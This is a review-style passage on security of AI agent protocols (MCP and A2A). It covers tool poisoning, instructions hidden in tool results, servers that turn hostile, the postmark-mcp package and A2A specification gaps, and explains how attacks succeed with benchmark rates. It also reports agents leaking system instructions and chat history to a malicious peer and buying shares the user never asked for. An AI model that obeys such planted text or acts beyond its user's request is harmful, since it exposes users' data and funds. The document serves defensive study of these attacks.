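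The agent never called the hostile tool. The user saw it use the trusted email tool, as requested, and the only sign of trouble was the address in the call's arguments. The email server received a well-formed request from a client with permission to send mail, so there was no basis for refusing it. The hostile server's role in the attack ended when it listed its tools, so a log of tool calls would not show its involvement.

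*MCP-ITP* (2026), which automates the writing of such descriptions, uses the same arrangement of one benign and one hostile server. A cruder method gives the hostile tool the same name as a trusted one. Shaikh and Montaruli did this in 14 of their 45 scenarios, and Pydantic AI, one of the frameworks they tested, refused to register the duplicates. That check does not stop a description that only mentions the other tool.

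### Instructions in a result

A tool result is supposed to be data that answers a question. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes a remote server built to test what happens when a tool result also contains instructions. The server returned useful documentation for programming libraries, but it also had a tool for sending feedback, which was used for the attack. The instructions to the agent were disguised as company policy.

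The user typically sees the model's answer and perhaps a collapsed view of the tool's result. The message is valid in form because a result can contain any text. The server's operator may not be at fault. In the GitHub case that Wallarm describes, a legitimate server delivered text written by a stranger.

Attackers need to word instructions differently for tool results and tool descriptions. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) took instructions that an earlier benchmark had planted in results and moved them into descriptions. On Qwen3-8b, a small open model, these instructions succeeded at most 0.1% of the time. Attacks written for descriptions succeeded on the same model 14.0% of the time, or 41.8% when it reasoned before answering. Wang and colleagues think the model pays attention to a result because it is the newest text in the context. They think a description, as one of many,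 has to specify when the model should act and give it a plausible reason.

### Sampling

Sampling reverses the usual direction of a request. The server sends the host a prompt, and the host runs its model on the prompt and returns the completion. This lets a developer build a server that needs a language model without paying for one. *MCPSECBENCH* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes sampling as a way to support workflows with several steps and human review.

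When a server asks for a completion, the host has to assume that the request serves the task the user connected the server for. A hostile server can use the request to run its own jobs at the user's expense. It can also ask the host to attach context from the connected servers, and if the host agrees, the completion may return some of that context to the hostile server. The request is valid because the feature exists to let servers ask for completions.

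The MCP specification recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to inspect and refuse both the prompt and the completion in sampling, so what the user sees depends on the host. The maintainers have since deprecated sampling. It has received less attention than the other channels, and none of the 17 attacks in MCPSecBench uses it.

### How often models comply

Wang and colleagues were the first to measure tool poisoning on a large scale. They collected 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and wrote 1,348 test cases with the help of language models. Each case paired an innocent user request with a poisoned tool, whose description was written to make the model misuse one of the legitimate tools. They counted an attack as successful if the model produced the harmful call.

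Across 20 model settings, all from 2025 or earlier, the mean attack success rate was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was at 34.3%. The most effective attacks changed one parameter of a call the user wanted anyway, such as the recipient of an email. They succeeded 46.7% of the time, perhaps because the model's action still looked like the one the user had asked for. Every model explicitly refused less than 3% of the time. Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models were often easier to attack, which they attributed to those models following instructions better.

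In the February 2026 revision of MCPSecBench, Yang and colleagues ran each attack 15 times on three complete applications: Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1, and Cursor 2.3.29. Tool poisoning succeeded every time on all three. Attacks in which a server worked normally at first and then became malicious succeeded in 93.3% of attempts on Claude Desktop and Cursor and 73.3% on OpenAI's platform.

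Those figures are less alarming than they look. "Tool poisoning" in this benchmark meant a description that got the model to prefer the hostile tool to a similar harmless one, which is much easier than getting it to steal a key. Fifteen runs of one scenario are also weak evidence about other scenarios. The low rates can mislead too. Shadowing succeeded in only 6.7% of attempts on Cursor, but Yang and colleagues traced this to a limit on consecutive tool calls. Instructions planted in a file never succeeded on OpenAI's platform, but the model had tried to follow them and failed because of file path errors.

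The newest measurement, from July 2026, had more mixed results. Shaikh and Montaruli ran 18 models through 11 agent frameworks (libraries for building hosts) and, as a baseline, OpenAI's programming interface. They tested each combination against 45 attack scenarios, for 9,720 tests in all. An honest server gave the agent tools for reading files and sending web requests, a hostile server supplied the poisoned text, and a planted file contained a secret. A separate machine-readable log recorded any request that reached the attacker's address.

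The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of valid tests. Amazon Nova Pro had the highest rate, 49.7%, and Claude Fable 5 the lowest, 0.4%. The framework made much less difference, with nine of the 12 setups falling between 23.4% and 26.1%. None of the frameworks deliberately checked descriptions for instructions.

The headline success rate measures how often the agent followed the attacker's instructions, not how often data escaped. Of the 2,113 successes, 255 delivered the secret to the attacker's address and another 487 produced a request without it. In most of the others, the agent made the call the attacker wanted, but to a dummy tool that recorded the call and sent nothing on.

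In these tests, better models were not always easier to attack. The failure rate fell from 14.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.9% for Claude Sonnet 5, but rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3. Shaikh and Montaruli suspect that the difference comes from how much effort each developer puts into safety training, which seems plausible, but their experiment can't establish it. In four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

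The very low rates come with two caveats. The provider's content filter blocked some requests to Claude Fable 5 before the model answered, and Shaikh and Montaruli excluded those requests. Counting them all as successful attacks, which is surely too harsh, would raise the model's rate from 0.4% to 13.5%. More importantly, every model faced the same scenarios, drawn from published techniques. Newer models may have seen similar attacks in training, and nobody rewrote an attack after it failed, as a determined attacker would.

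*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) suggests that better models help against some attacks that rely on the wording of a tool's description. It tested browser agents that get their tools from web pages, comparing GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three of the five wording-based attacks were less effective on the newer models, and the other two were equally effective. Two attacks that relied only on a hostile tool being present still succeeded 94% and 100% of the time. Models can learn to distrust strange instructions, but a hostile tool that looks ordinary has few warning signs for them to detect.

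### Servers that behave well first

Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *TrustShiftProbe*, studied servers that answer honestly for a while and then start to alter their results. If *r* is the honest result of call number *t*, and *N* is the call at which the server turns, the agent receives

r̃ₜ = rₜ when t < N, and r̃ₜ = A(rₜ) when t ≥ N

where *A* is the attacker's alteration. The tool descriptions stay the same throughout. A host that asked for fresh approval whenever a description changed would therefore notice nothing, and neither would someone who tested the server briefly before connecting it.

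The benchmark has 360 tasks, ten for each of nine kinds of alteration in each of four areas (financial analysis, navigation, web browsing and code repositories). GPT-4o wrote the tasks, along with the correct and false values needed to score them. Six models ran in the same agent program, with at most 15 tool calls per session. Rostamzadeh and colleagues counted only sessions in which the agent had received an altered result. The attack succeeded if the agent's final answer used the false value, and failed if the agent answered correctly or pointed out the manipulation.

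The overall attack success rate was 69.5%. GPT-5 had the lowest rate, 60.2%, followed by o4-mini (69.2%), Qwen3.5 Flash (69.5%), Claude Opus 4.8 (70.9%), Grok 4.3 (73.8%) and GPT-4.1 (74.1%). The kind of alteration mattered far more than the model. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the six models, without a defence and with SHIELD, the defence Rostamzadeh and colleagues built.

| What the server does after it turns | No defence | With SHIELD |
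|---|---|---|
| Returns nothing, or times out | 94.3–100% | 94.3–100% |
| Cuts the reply short, as if other software had failed | 27.5–90.0% | 22.5–58.3% |
| Removes notes about how to handle private data | 75.0–100% | 25.0–52.5% |
| Fakes a partial authorization failure and omits restrictions on the data | 70.0–100% | 0–75.0% |
| Returns genuine data about the wrong thing | 79.5–94.6% | 69.7–81.3% |
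| Reverses the meaning of a result | 67.5–100% | 22.5–50.0% |
| Shifts values gradually | 68.6–85.7% | 37.1–42.9% |
| Tries to get secrets from outside the task in one step | 5.3–11.4% | 3.2–11.4% |
| Gathers secrets piece by piece over several calls | 0–54.8% | 0–39.3% |

Most of the successful attacks involved false or missing information. Attempts to extract secrets usually failed, although the piecemeal version worked on Claude Opus 4.8 in 54.8% of sessions. The same model failed in only 1.5% of Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. The two results are compatible because in those tests the model mostly had to refuse suspicious requests, whereas here it mostly had to doubt a plausible answer from its only source. A careful person with one source would often be fooled too. When the server returns nothing, "success" may just mean that the agent could not finish the task.

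Rostamzadeh and colleagues conclude that the honest phase is what makes the agent more trusting, but their experiment doesn't show this. To show it, they would have to compare these servers with ones that alter results from the first call. Their model allows this by setting *N* to zero, but they report no such run. They write that agents refuse such a "cold" attack far more easily, without giving a rate for it. The honest phase clearly helps an attacker get past tests made before deployment, though it is still unclear whether it also makes the agent more trusting.

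SHIELD sits between the host and the server and uses the honest phase to learn what normal replies look like. It first looks for structural changes, such as missing fields or a suddenly empty list. It then compares numbers and record counts with those in earlier replies. Finally, a language model can judge whether a reply still makes sense for the task. If a check raises a serious enough warning, SHIELD blocks the reply.

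This reduced the overall success rate to 42.7%, while SHIELD wrongly flagged 7.7% of honest calls. It worked well on financial data, where the rate fell from 73.8% to 28.9%, but barely helped with code repositories (70.0% to 64.7%), whose long and varied replies make changes harder to spot. It also cannot supply data that the server withholds, and it cannot easily detect accurate figures for the wrong company. If a server returned false data from the start, SHIELD would treat that data as normal. A server could also shift its values slowly enough to stay under the threshold.

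### The postmark-mcp package

The best-documented case outside the laboratory is an email server called `postmark-mcp`, which someone published on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. It copied a genuine MCP server from the email company Postmark. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, added one line of code. According to the security company Koi, which discovered it, the line made the server send a hidden copy of every email to the developer's own domain.

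Postmark confirmed the impersonation and the hidden copies, and said it had never published its server on npm before the incident. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database, also lists the package as malicious from version 1.0.16. Koi says the developer did not answer its questions but removed the package from npm, which left existing installations running.

The scale of the theft is much less certain. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day were leaking from about 300 organisations. It started from 1,500 weekly downloads, assumed that a fifth were in active use, and guessed how many emails each organisation sent. The healthcare email company Paubox gives a total of 1,643 downloads, but neither company's figure is a count of victims.

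The package may also have had little time to earn trust. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September, only two days before the malicious version. Koi, however, describes 15 clean versions that developers came to rely on, and Rostamzadeh and colleagues cite the package as a real example of their staged attack. If ThaiCERT's date is right, developers probably trusted the package more for its familiar name than for its track record.

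The agent asked the server to send an email, and the server sent it, but the server's own code added an extra recipient. The server did not steer the model. Every MCP message could be valid and the model could behave perfectly, because the theft happened after the call arrived. The trust assumption was that the server would do only what its description said.

### Is this just malware?

Several developers have responded to reports of these attacks by saying that a user who connects a hostile server is already compromised. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all of them. Microsoft said of its AutoGen framework that "the attacker must already control the MCP server" and that its documentation describes servers as trusted. deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, said users should vet a third-party server as they would any other third-party API.

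This is largely right for a server that runs on the user's own machine. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* notes that the usual installation commands run a package's code with all of the user's permissions. Such code can read an SSH key directly, without persuading a model to do it. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) records an extreme case from June 2026, a package called `mcp-server-postgres` that impersonated an official server. It ran a script on installation and sent out information about the machine before any agent could have connected to the server, so changing MCP would not have helped.

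The argument is much weaker for a remote server, which runs on its operator's computers and executes nothing on the user's. A remote weather service learns which city the user asked about, but its code cannot open the user's files. If another tool lets the agent read those files, a poisoned description can get the agent to fetch one and pass it along, giving the attacker access that the server never had. Shaikh and Montaruli ran their servers locally, but the poisoned text would travel in the same fields over a network.

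Tool servers also differ from ordinary APIs in what a dishonest reply can cause. A conventional program that requests a forecast does something fixed with the reply, such as displaying a temperature. A dishonest API can lie about the weather, but it can't make the program open the user's mailbox unless the program has a defect. An agent might open the mailbox even without a defect. Anyone vetting a server for an agent therefore has to consider everything else the agent can reach, and a remote operator can still change the server after the check.

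Running a local server in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access, leaves the same gap. The sandbox restricts the server's code, but the server still sends descriptions and results to a model outside the sandbox that may have tools the server lacks.

The objection still partly holds for remote servers. A remote email service could copy every message it sends, much as `postmark-mcp` did, and no protection for the model would stop it. Anyone who hands data to a supplier takes that risk, with or without an agent. But with an agent, a supplier trusted with one kind of data may also be able to reach the rest.

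## When a peer agent is compromised

A client gives up more control when it delegates a task to a peer agent than when it calls a tool. A2A hides a peer's work by design, so the client cannot check which tools the peer used, which other agents it involved or what data it kept.

*What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes an assistant at the data company Eon that uses both MCP and A2A. An MCP server returns rows from a database, and the caller decides what they mean. Eon's peer agent decides for itself which tables to combine and how to define a term such as "active customer". A hostile peer could therefore mislead its client by choosing a convenient definition, without falsifying any data.

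A peer can keep a conversation's history and use it in later tasks. It can pause a task to ask for information or credentials, and it can delegate part of the work to agents that the client has never dealt with. A compromised peer can misuse all these features without sending an irregular message.

Most attacks by tool servers have an equivalent for peer agents. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists Agent Cards that contain instructions to the client's model, cards that imitate a trusted agent's, and agents that turn hostile once others rely on them. Card text reaches a model in much the same way as a tool description. Eon's software generates a tool description from each peer's card, so the peer's description of itself determines when the assistant calls it.

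### How A2ABreak searched the specification

An attack on a protocol's rules has to get past every rule, including those in distant sections of a long document. In September 2026, Lotfi and colleagues published A2ABreak, a method that turns the text of A2A version 1.0.0 into a state machine and searches the state machine for attacks. The method relies mostly on language models, and people check the results between stages.

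Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the specification twice, once for definitions and once for sentences with keywords such as MUST and MAY. Merging the two readings and checking them against the text left 929 statements, most of which only specify the fields in a message. Claude Opus 4.6 used the 283 statements about states and transitions to build a separate state machine for each of six stages, from discovery to the end of a task. Joining the machines and removing duplicates left 37 states and 76 transitions, down from 245 transitions in the first version.

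Opus then looked for weak points, such as a sensitive step with no permission check. Five runs produced 17 apparently distinct candidates, and an automated check rejected one. Three of the researchers reviewed the other 16. They confirmed 11 and found one duplicate and four attacks that existing rules already blocked. Excluding the duplicate, precision was 11 out of 15, or 73.3%. To be confirmed, an attack had to work under full compliance, with every optional safeguard switched on.

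Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score of 84.6%. This score combines precision, *P*, with recall, *R*, the share of real vulnerabilities that a method finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With *P* at 11/15, a score of 84.6% requires *R* to be 1, meaning that A2ABreak missed none of the vulnerabilities it was scored against. Nobody has a complete list of A2A's vulnerabilities, so the recall can only refer to the candidates that A2ABreak itself produced. The score doesn't measure how many attacks A2ABreak never considered.

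The method may miss some attacks. On 14 older protocols with known state diagrams, it recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions. It produced 804 transitions in total, and Lotfi and colleagues attribute the extra ones to rules that the diagrams leave out. The state machine still seems useful. When they gave Opus only the specification, two runs produced nine candidate attacks, and all nine failed the same checks, mostly because existing rules prohibited them.

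### The eleven findings

Lotfi and colleagues explain three of their findings in detail. For the other eight, they give only a name, a classification and the relevant sections of the specification, so readers have to infer the rest.

| Stage | Finding | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Unattested skill claims | Nobody confirms the skills an agent lists on its card |
| Discovery | Key trust for signed cards | The rules do not settle whose signing keys a client should accept |
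| Initiation | Cross-client context injection | A conversation has no owner |
| Task execution | Leakage after revocation | An open stream of updates may continue after a client loses its access |
| Task execution | Artifact chunk integrity | A client that receives output in pieces cannot confirm that the whole is complete and unaltered |
| Task execution | Concurrent access | A task may change between the agent's check and the action that depends on it |
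| Task execution | Unverified webhook address | A client can direct updates to a web address without proving that it controls the address |
| Interruption | Authorization scope amplification | An agent may request wider permission than its task needs |
| Interruption | Multi-hop identity loss | The original user's identity does not travel with a delegated task |
| Interruption | Circular delegation deadlock | Agents that delegate in a circle may all wait for one another |
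| Interruption | No timeout for paused tasks | A paused task may wait forever |

According to their classification, eight of the eleven can expose data and two can only delay work. None of the three attacks they describe gives the attacker direct control of another party's agent. Context injection comes closest, because it puts the attacker's text into a history that a model reads while working for someone else.

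### Entering another client's conversation

The earlier example showed half of this attack. An outside contractor obtained the payroll department's figures by sending the HR agent the context identifier of someone else's conversation. The A2A Protocol specification explicitly allows a client to start a new task in an existing conversation this way.

Two recommendations make the leak more likely. Agents SHOULD treat all tasks with the same context identifier as one session, and they SHOULD use the shared context to make their answers relevant. An agent that follows both will draw on the payroll department's messages when it answers the contractor.

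The contractor's messages also become part of the history, and the attacker can return later to add more. Suppose one message states that an employee has a new bank account. When the payroll software later asks the HR agent to prepare the month's payments, the model reads that statement alongside the genuine messages.

To do this, the attacker needs a valid identifier. The examples in the specification use long strings that nobody could guess, so the attacker would have to find one in a log or get it through another flaw. Some developers also use the identifier to carry information. Eon builds it from the names of the application, the user and the session, because A2A has no standard field for the person asking. Schifter notes that this works because Eon runs both agents. If a peer accepted such identifiers from unknown callers without a further check, a caller could claim to act for any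 user.

It is debatable whether the rules permit the attack. The binding rules on authorization require checks on every request and refer to "tasks and other resources". Lotfi and colleagues read them more narrowly than they are written, as covering operations on tasks but not conversations. In *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents, reads them as covering every operation. Under that broader reading, a server that let the contractor in without any check would be breaking the rules.

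However, the same section lets each agent define who may access what. A developer could comply by letting any client join any conversation and checking only that the client is logged in. The finding therefore holds only in a narrower form. The specification requires some decision about access but does not establish that a conversation belongs to the client that started it.

At least one reviewer on the A2A project regards this as intentional. In March 2026, six months before A2ABreak, a developer named amit-raut reported the same weakness in version 0.3.25 of A2A's Python SDK and submitted a code change that added an optional ownership check. The reviewer, mikeas1, replied that the authorization model for a context is "entirely up to the agent developer" and that the SDK could not enforce a single policy, though it could make plugging one in easier. amit-raut agreed that the protocol deliberately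 leaves this to developers.

That exchange is a problem for Lotfi and colleagues, who do not count a gap as a vulnerability if the designers left it deliberately. They could answer that a comment on a code change is not part of the specification, and that a developer who reads only the specification gets no warning. The report also shows that the problem affected real code, because the official library accepted another client's identifier by default.

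### Losing the original user

A2A handles identity in the connection between two agents, not in the messages. When one agent calls another, the receiver can check the caller's credentials. If the receiver then delegates to a third agent, it uses its own credentials, and the third agent has no standard way to learn who made the original request.

Suppose an employee asks the company's assistant to arrange a trip. The assistant delegates to a travel agency's agent, which an attacker controls, and that agent delegates the flight booking to an airline's agent. The airline's agent needs access to the employee's frequent-flyer account, so it moves its task to the "authorization required" state. The agency's agent then moves its own task to the same state, which passes the request to the assistant, and the assistant passes it to the employee.

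The employee now sees a request from the company's own assistant. The request contains an explanation, but no field that reliably identifies the airline's agent or shows how many agents are in between. The company that runs the frequent-flyer scheme has no more information than the employee when the employee asks it for a credential. If the agents pass the credential back down the chain, the agency's agent can copy it and reuse it later.

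The A2A specification warns that credentials passed along a chain are exposed to every agent in it, and recommends sending them directly to the agent that needs them, over a secure channel outside A2A. If they must go through the chain, they SHOULD work only for the agent that made the request. If everyone follows such recommendations, as Lotfi and colleagues assume, simple interception should fail.

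They reply that nobody can tie a credential to the right agent if the protocol does not identify that agent. This seems correct, but tying the credential to an agent changes the attack. The agency's agent can no longer rely on copying a credential meant for the airline, so it has to deceive the employee instead. It can present itself as the agent that needs the credential or make up its own request, and the employee will still see a message from the familiar assistant.

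By August 2026, according to Ghumare, the specification also included rules against treating the "authorization required" state as permission for anything and against assuming that a credential obtained during one pause covers later messages. Those rules limit what an honest agent does with a permission, but the employee can't tell from them who is asking for it.

Eon ran into the same omission without an attacker. Its definitions depend on a person's role, so a question that arrives without the person's identity gets the answer meant for a service account. Answers also arrived without their origin. If a peer reported that tasks had succeeded 41,203 times in a week, the assistant repeated the number as fact, although the report didn't include which tables the peer had used or how recent they were. Eon wrote its own extension to carry that information.

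### Skills that nobody has checked

An agent's owner writes the skill descriptions on its card. Ghumare points out that A2A doesn't define what skills mean, so a language model or the developer's own routing rules usually match tasks to agents.

Lotfi and colleagues describe an attack in which a malicious agent advertises a skill in a sensitive field, such as reviewing contracts. A client finds the agent's card, selects the agent because of that description, logs in and sends a confidential contract. The malicious agent keeps a copy, returns an invented review and marks the task as completed. Every message in this exchange is valid. If the client passes the review to other agents, those agents will work from the invented review too. LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle* describes a more aggressive version, in which an attacker abuses the card to win every task.

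Signing the card does not help with this. To sign a card, the vendor first puts it into a standard form, *m*, so that spacing and the order of fields make no difference. It then computes a signature, *s*, from *m* and a private key that only the vendor holds. The client runs a check with the matching public key:

Verify(public key, m, s)

The signature check succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly this card, so it detects any later change to the text. But it does not test the agent's behavior, so a card with a false description can still have a valid signature. The vendor can also replace the agent's software without changing the card.

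Even proof of the publisher's identity depends on where the client gets the public key. A card may include a web address for its own key. If the client uses whatever key it finds there, a stranger can put a well-known company's name on a card, sign it and pass the check. To prevent this, the client must already know that the key belongs to that company. Under the specification, clients MAY keep a store of trusted keys but do not have to, which appears to be the gap behind the second finding in the table. According to Ghumare, a client should verify the signature and then decide separately whether to trust the organization behind the key with the work.

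*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope with misleading cards. In one test, an agent received a genuine card and ten altered copies, and the attack counted as successful unless the agent accepted the genuine card and rejected all ten copies. This standard is severe, because an agent that wrongly rejected the genuine card also counted as compromised. It is also hard to see how a model could identify the genuine card from its text alone, without a trusted key or a list of known addresses.

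In another test, Li and colleagues placed an agent with hidden functions among honest ones and measured how much worse the group did on ordinary tasks. This measure captures sabotage but would miss an agent that did its job well while secretly copying the data.

### How strong is the evidence?

Lotfi and colleagues checked the three findings above with formal models in Alloy and TLA+. These tools take a precise description of a system and search its possible states for one that violates a stated property. Each search found a violation with A2A's existing protections included in the model, and adding the missing rule removed it.

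This is good evidence that the attacks follow from the rules as Lotfi and colleagues understand them, but weaker evidence about the specification itself, because they also wrote the models. If they read the section on authorization too narrowly, the model of conversation ownership probably has the same error. The other eight findings have had only the automated checks and a manual review of about 15 minutes or less each.

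The paper tests none of the eleven attacks against a live deployment and leaves a testbed for reproducing them to future work, so it is unclear how many working agents are exposed. A careful developer may well record who started each conversation, as many web applications do with their users' data, but the definition counts a gap in the specification even if most developers close it.

Li and colleagues provide some evidence from running software. They tried six attacks on the A2A project's official demonstration agents for travel, healthcare and finance, and several succeeded every time. Two of the attacks resemble findings in the table. In one, an attacker's prompts cause agents to keep sending work back to each other. In the other, the attacker opens many tasks that wait for input and never supplies it.

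Two more of the six exploit ordinary web weaknesses. One uses a file reference to make an agent fetch an internal address, and the other hides a script in an artifact so that a user's browser runs the script. The specification requires programs to validate file references, so at least the first looks more like an implementation defect than a gap in A2A. Demonstration code is also a poor guide to what companies run in production.

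Lotfi and colleagues reported what they consider the most severe findings, context injection and identity loss, to A2A's maintainers. They say the project's Technical Steering Committee has responded and they are working with the committee to address the issues in the specification. They do not describe the response, and a web search found no later public statement from the committee.

### A peer that keeps asking questions

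Unit 42 studied an attack it calls agent session smuggling, which a malicious peer can carry out without exploiting a gap in the specification. The peer accepts a legitimate task, adds exchanges before it answers, and then delivers what the client asked for. Unit 42 built two demonstrations with a financial assistant that served the user and a malicious research assistant.

In the first, the user looked at an investment portfolio and then asked for news about the AI market. The financial assistant delegated the news request to the research assistant, which replied with a series of apparently harmless questions. The financial assistant answered them, and by the end it had revealed its system instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. The activity log has 17 entries between the original request and the final answer, alternating between calls to the research assistant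 and its replies.

The second demonstration used a tool that buys shares. The research assistant returned the news summary along with additional "requirements", and the financial assistant bought ten shares the user had not asked for. Unit 42 assumed the attacker already knew about the tool, perhaps from the first attack. Unit 42 could see the assistants' exchanges in both demonstrations because it used a developer's interface. An ordinary chat window would probably have shown only the news.

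The financial assistant sent every answer and made the purchase based on its own model's output. The research assistant did not access its memory or call its tools. Asking for more input is a normal part of A2A, and a useful client has to answer reasonable questions. The difficulty is recognizing that a request for market news does not require the user's chat history. The deployment made the second attack worse by letting the financial assistant buy shares without anyone's confirmation.

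Unit 42 therefore writes that its research reveals no vulnerability in A2A itself. This is consistent with the work of Lotfi and colleagues, who were looking for missing rules. Even if A2A added an owner to every conversation and a verified identity to every hop, a properly identified research assistant could still ask its questions.

The demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but Unit 42 reports no success rate and had not seen the attack outside its own tests. Its parent company sells products to protect AI systems.

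Unit 42 also goes too far in claiming that the attack is not possible in MCP. It argues that MCP servers usually keep no history and do not use AI models. That may describe most of them, but MCP allows both, and some of the hostile servers in the previous section changed their behavior over a series of calls. Peer agents do, however, routinely hold long exchanges of questions, which are unusual for a tool.

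### Other agent protocols

Some of A2A's trust problems arise in any system where agents from different owners find each other, though protocols handle discovery differently. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) compares A2A with CORAL and the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), an IBM protocol that later merged into A2A. It describes A2A's approach as declarative, because agents publish their own descriptions, and ACP's as based on a registry. A registry's operator can check new entries, but the registry helps only if the operator does so. The altered cards in A2ASecBench represent entries that an attacker has placed in a registry.

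*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares MCP and A2A with two less common protocols, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and Agora. ANP gives each agent a decentralized identifier, so agents can authenticate one another without a central authority. This is a stronger basis for identity than an optional signature. But ANP agents also declare their own capabilities, so an agent can still attract work by claiming valuable skills it lacks. Better identity alone therefore does not prevent the unverified skill claims that Lotfi and colleagues found in A2A.

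In Agora, agents negotiate how they will communicate and record the result in shared protocol documents. According to Anbiaee and colleagues, Agora's design assumes that agents cooperate and has no explicit threat model. A protocol like this might show few vulnerabilities under the test that Lotfi and colleagues apply to A2A and still be no safer.

Anbiaee and colleagues also warn that A2A sets no strict limit on how long an access token for a sensitive operation remains valid, and that tokens often grant more access than a task needs. A compromised peer that obtains such a token could use it for longer and for more purposes than the client intended.

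Anbiaee and colleagues also rate the four protocols on twelve risks across setup, operation and updates. Each risk gets a likelihood, *L*, and an impact, *I*, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and the product *R* = *L* × *I* determines the overall level. A product of 6 or 9 counts as high. The ratings are structured expert judgments based on specifications and design documents, not frequencies measured from incidents. Some details also call for caution. For example, they write that MCP gained token-based authentication in "v1.2", although MCP identifies its revisions by date. Their comparison is more useful as a list of what to check in each protocol than as a safety ranking.

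## How compromise passes from one component to the next

A compromised tool server or peer agent usually has direct contact with only one agent. To do wider damage, it has to get that agent to misuse a second server or send a harmful request to a second agent. The shared protocols may make this easier, or they may only carry text that would do the same harm over any other connection. Changing the protocols would help much more in the first case.

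### From one server to another

MCP gives servers no way to message each other, so an attack that starts at one server reaches another through the model's context window. Suppose an agent uses a hostile weather server and a company's customer database. The weather server adds an instruction to its forecast, telling the model to include the customer list in its next request to the server. If the model complies, it queries the database, and the reply goes into the context window. The model then copies the list into an argument of its next call to the weather server, where the attacker can read it.

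Data can also leak without any instruction, because a model may include something it learned from one server in a request to another. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) calls this context bleed and distinguishes it from capability chaining, in which an attacker combines tools that are harmless individually, such as one that reads files and one that sends email. Of the three MCP security benchmarks the paper compares, only one tests for context bleed, and only partly, so there is little evidence of how often it happens.

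A developer could connect the weather service and the database without MCP, by writing functions into the application for the model to call. The text would still end up in one context window, and the attack could follow the same steps. An experiment is needed to find out whether MCP makes the attack succeed more often.

### The same tools with and without MCP

In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) adapted 710 attack scenarios from two prompt injection benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and wrote 137 new ones for features specific to MCP. They ran one set of tests with the benchmarks' tools wrapped in MCP servers and another with equivalent tools connected through direct function calls.

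They report using the same tool behavior, planted text and prompting strategy in both sets. They also slowed the direct calls to match MCP's delays. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

| Attack | Direct calls | MCP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in content the agent retrieves | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 points |
| Manipulated tool results | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 points |
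| Attacks that cross from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 points |
| Prompts sent through sampling | not possible | 67.2% | none |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 points |

On these figures, MCP doubles the attacker's overall success rate. Maloyan and Namiot summarize the effect as an increase of "23–41%", but that range leaves out the 16.6-point difference in the first row. The range is also in percentage points. The relative increases run from 53% to 211%.

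The overall rates are also hard to interpret. The 26.4% for direct calls is the unweighted average of the three rows above it, but the MCP figure doesn't match the unweighted average of its rows, which is 57.1% with sampling and 53.7% without it. If the MCP figure is a weighted average that includes sampling, the two totals cover different attacks.

Maloyan and Namiot's second estimate, an increase of 7 to 15 points, comes from a comparison with the benchmarks' published results. One of those results is a safety score, which measures how often agents behave safely, so it cannot be compared directly with an attack success rate.

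In a further test, they varied the number of connected servers while keeping one of them hostile. The attack success rate rose from 47.8% with one server to 58.4% with two, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. These figures fit a simple pattern, where *n* is the number of servers:

success rate ≈ 1 − 0.522 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹

Each added server cuts the attacker's failures by about a fifth, as expected if every new server gave the attack another, roughly independent chance. But an agent with five sets of directly connected tools might offer the same chances, and Maloyan and Namiot report no comparable series of measurements for direct calls. The rise in successful attacks may therefore come from having more tools, however a developer connects them.

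Other writers have repeated the main figures without these qualifications. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) gives the 23–41% range as an established finding. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, attributes a 78.3% success rate with five servers to Unit 42 but links to another company's blog. The figure is the same as Maloyan and Namiot's, so it probably comes from them.

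### What could cause the gap

A model responds to the text it receives, whatever software delivered it. If the tools, payloads and prompts had been identical, the model would have received nearly the same text in both sets of tests, and a gap of 26 points would be very surprising. Something else probably differed. The MCP client might have labelled tool results differently or shown the model more tools at once.

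Maloyan and Namiot blame the lack of isolation between servers, since the context window mixes text from all of them without recording where it came from. This explains why the attacks are possible, but not why MCP is worse, because direct function calls also put their results into the context window. It is also unclear how they adapted a cross-server attack to a system without servers.

The wording of the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, appears to matter a good deal. In the same study, adding a sentence that told the model never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation reduced the success rate of cross-server attacks from 61.3% to 47.2%, closing about a third of the gap with direct calls. The host's developer writes this prompt, and MCP does not specify it.

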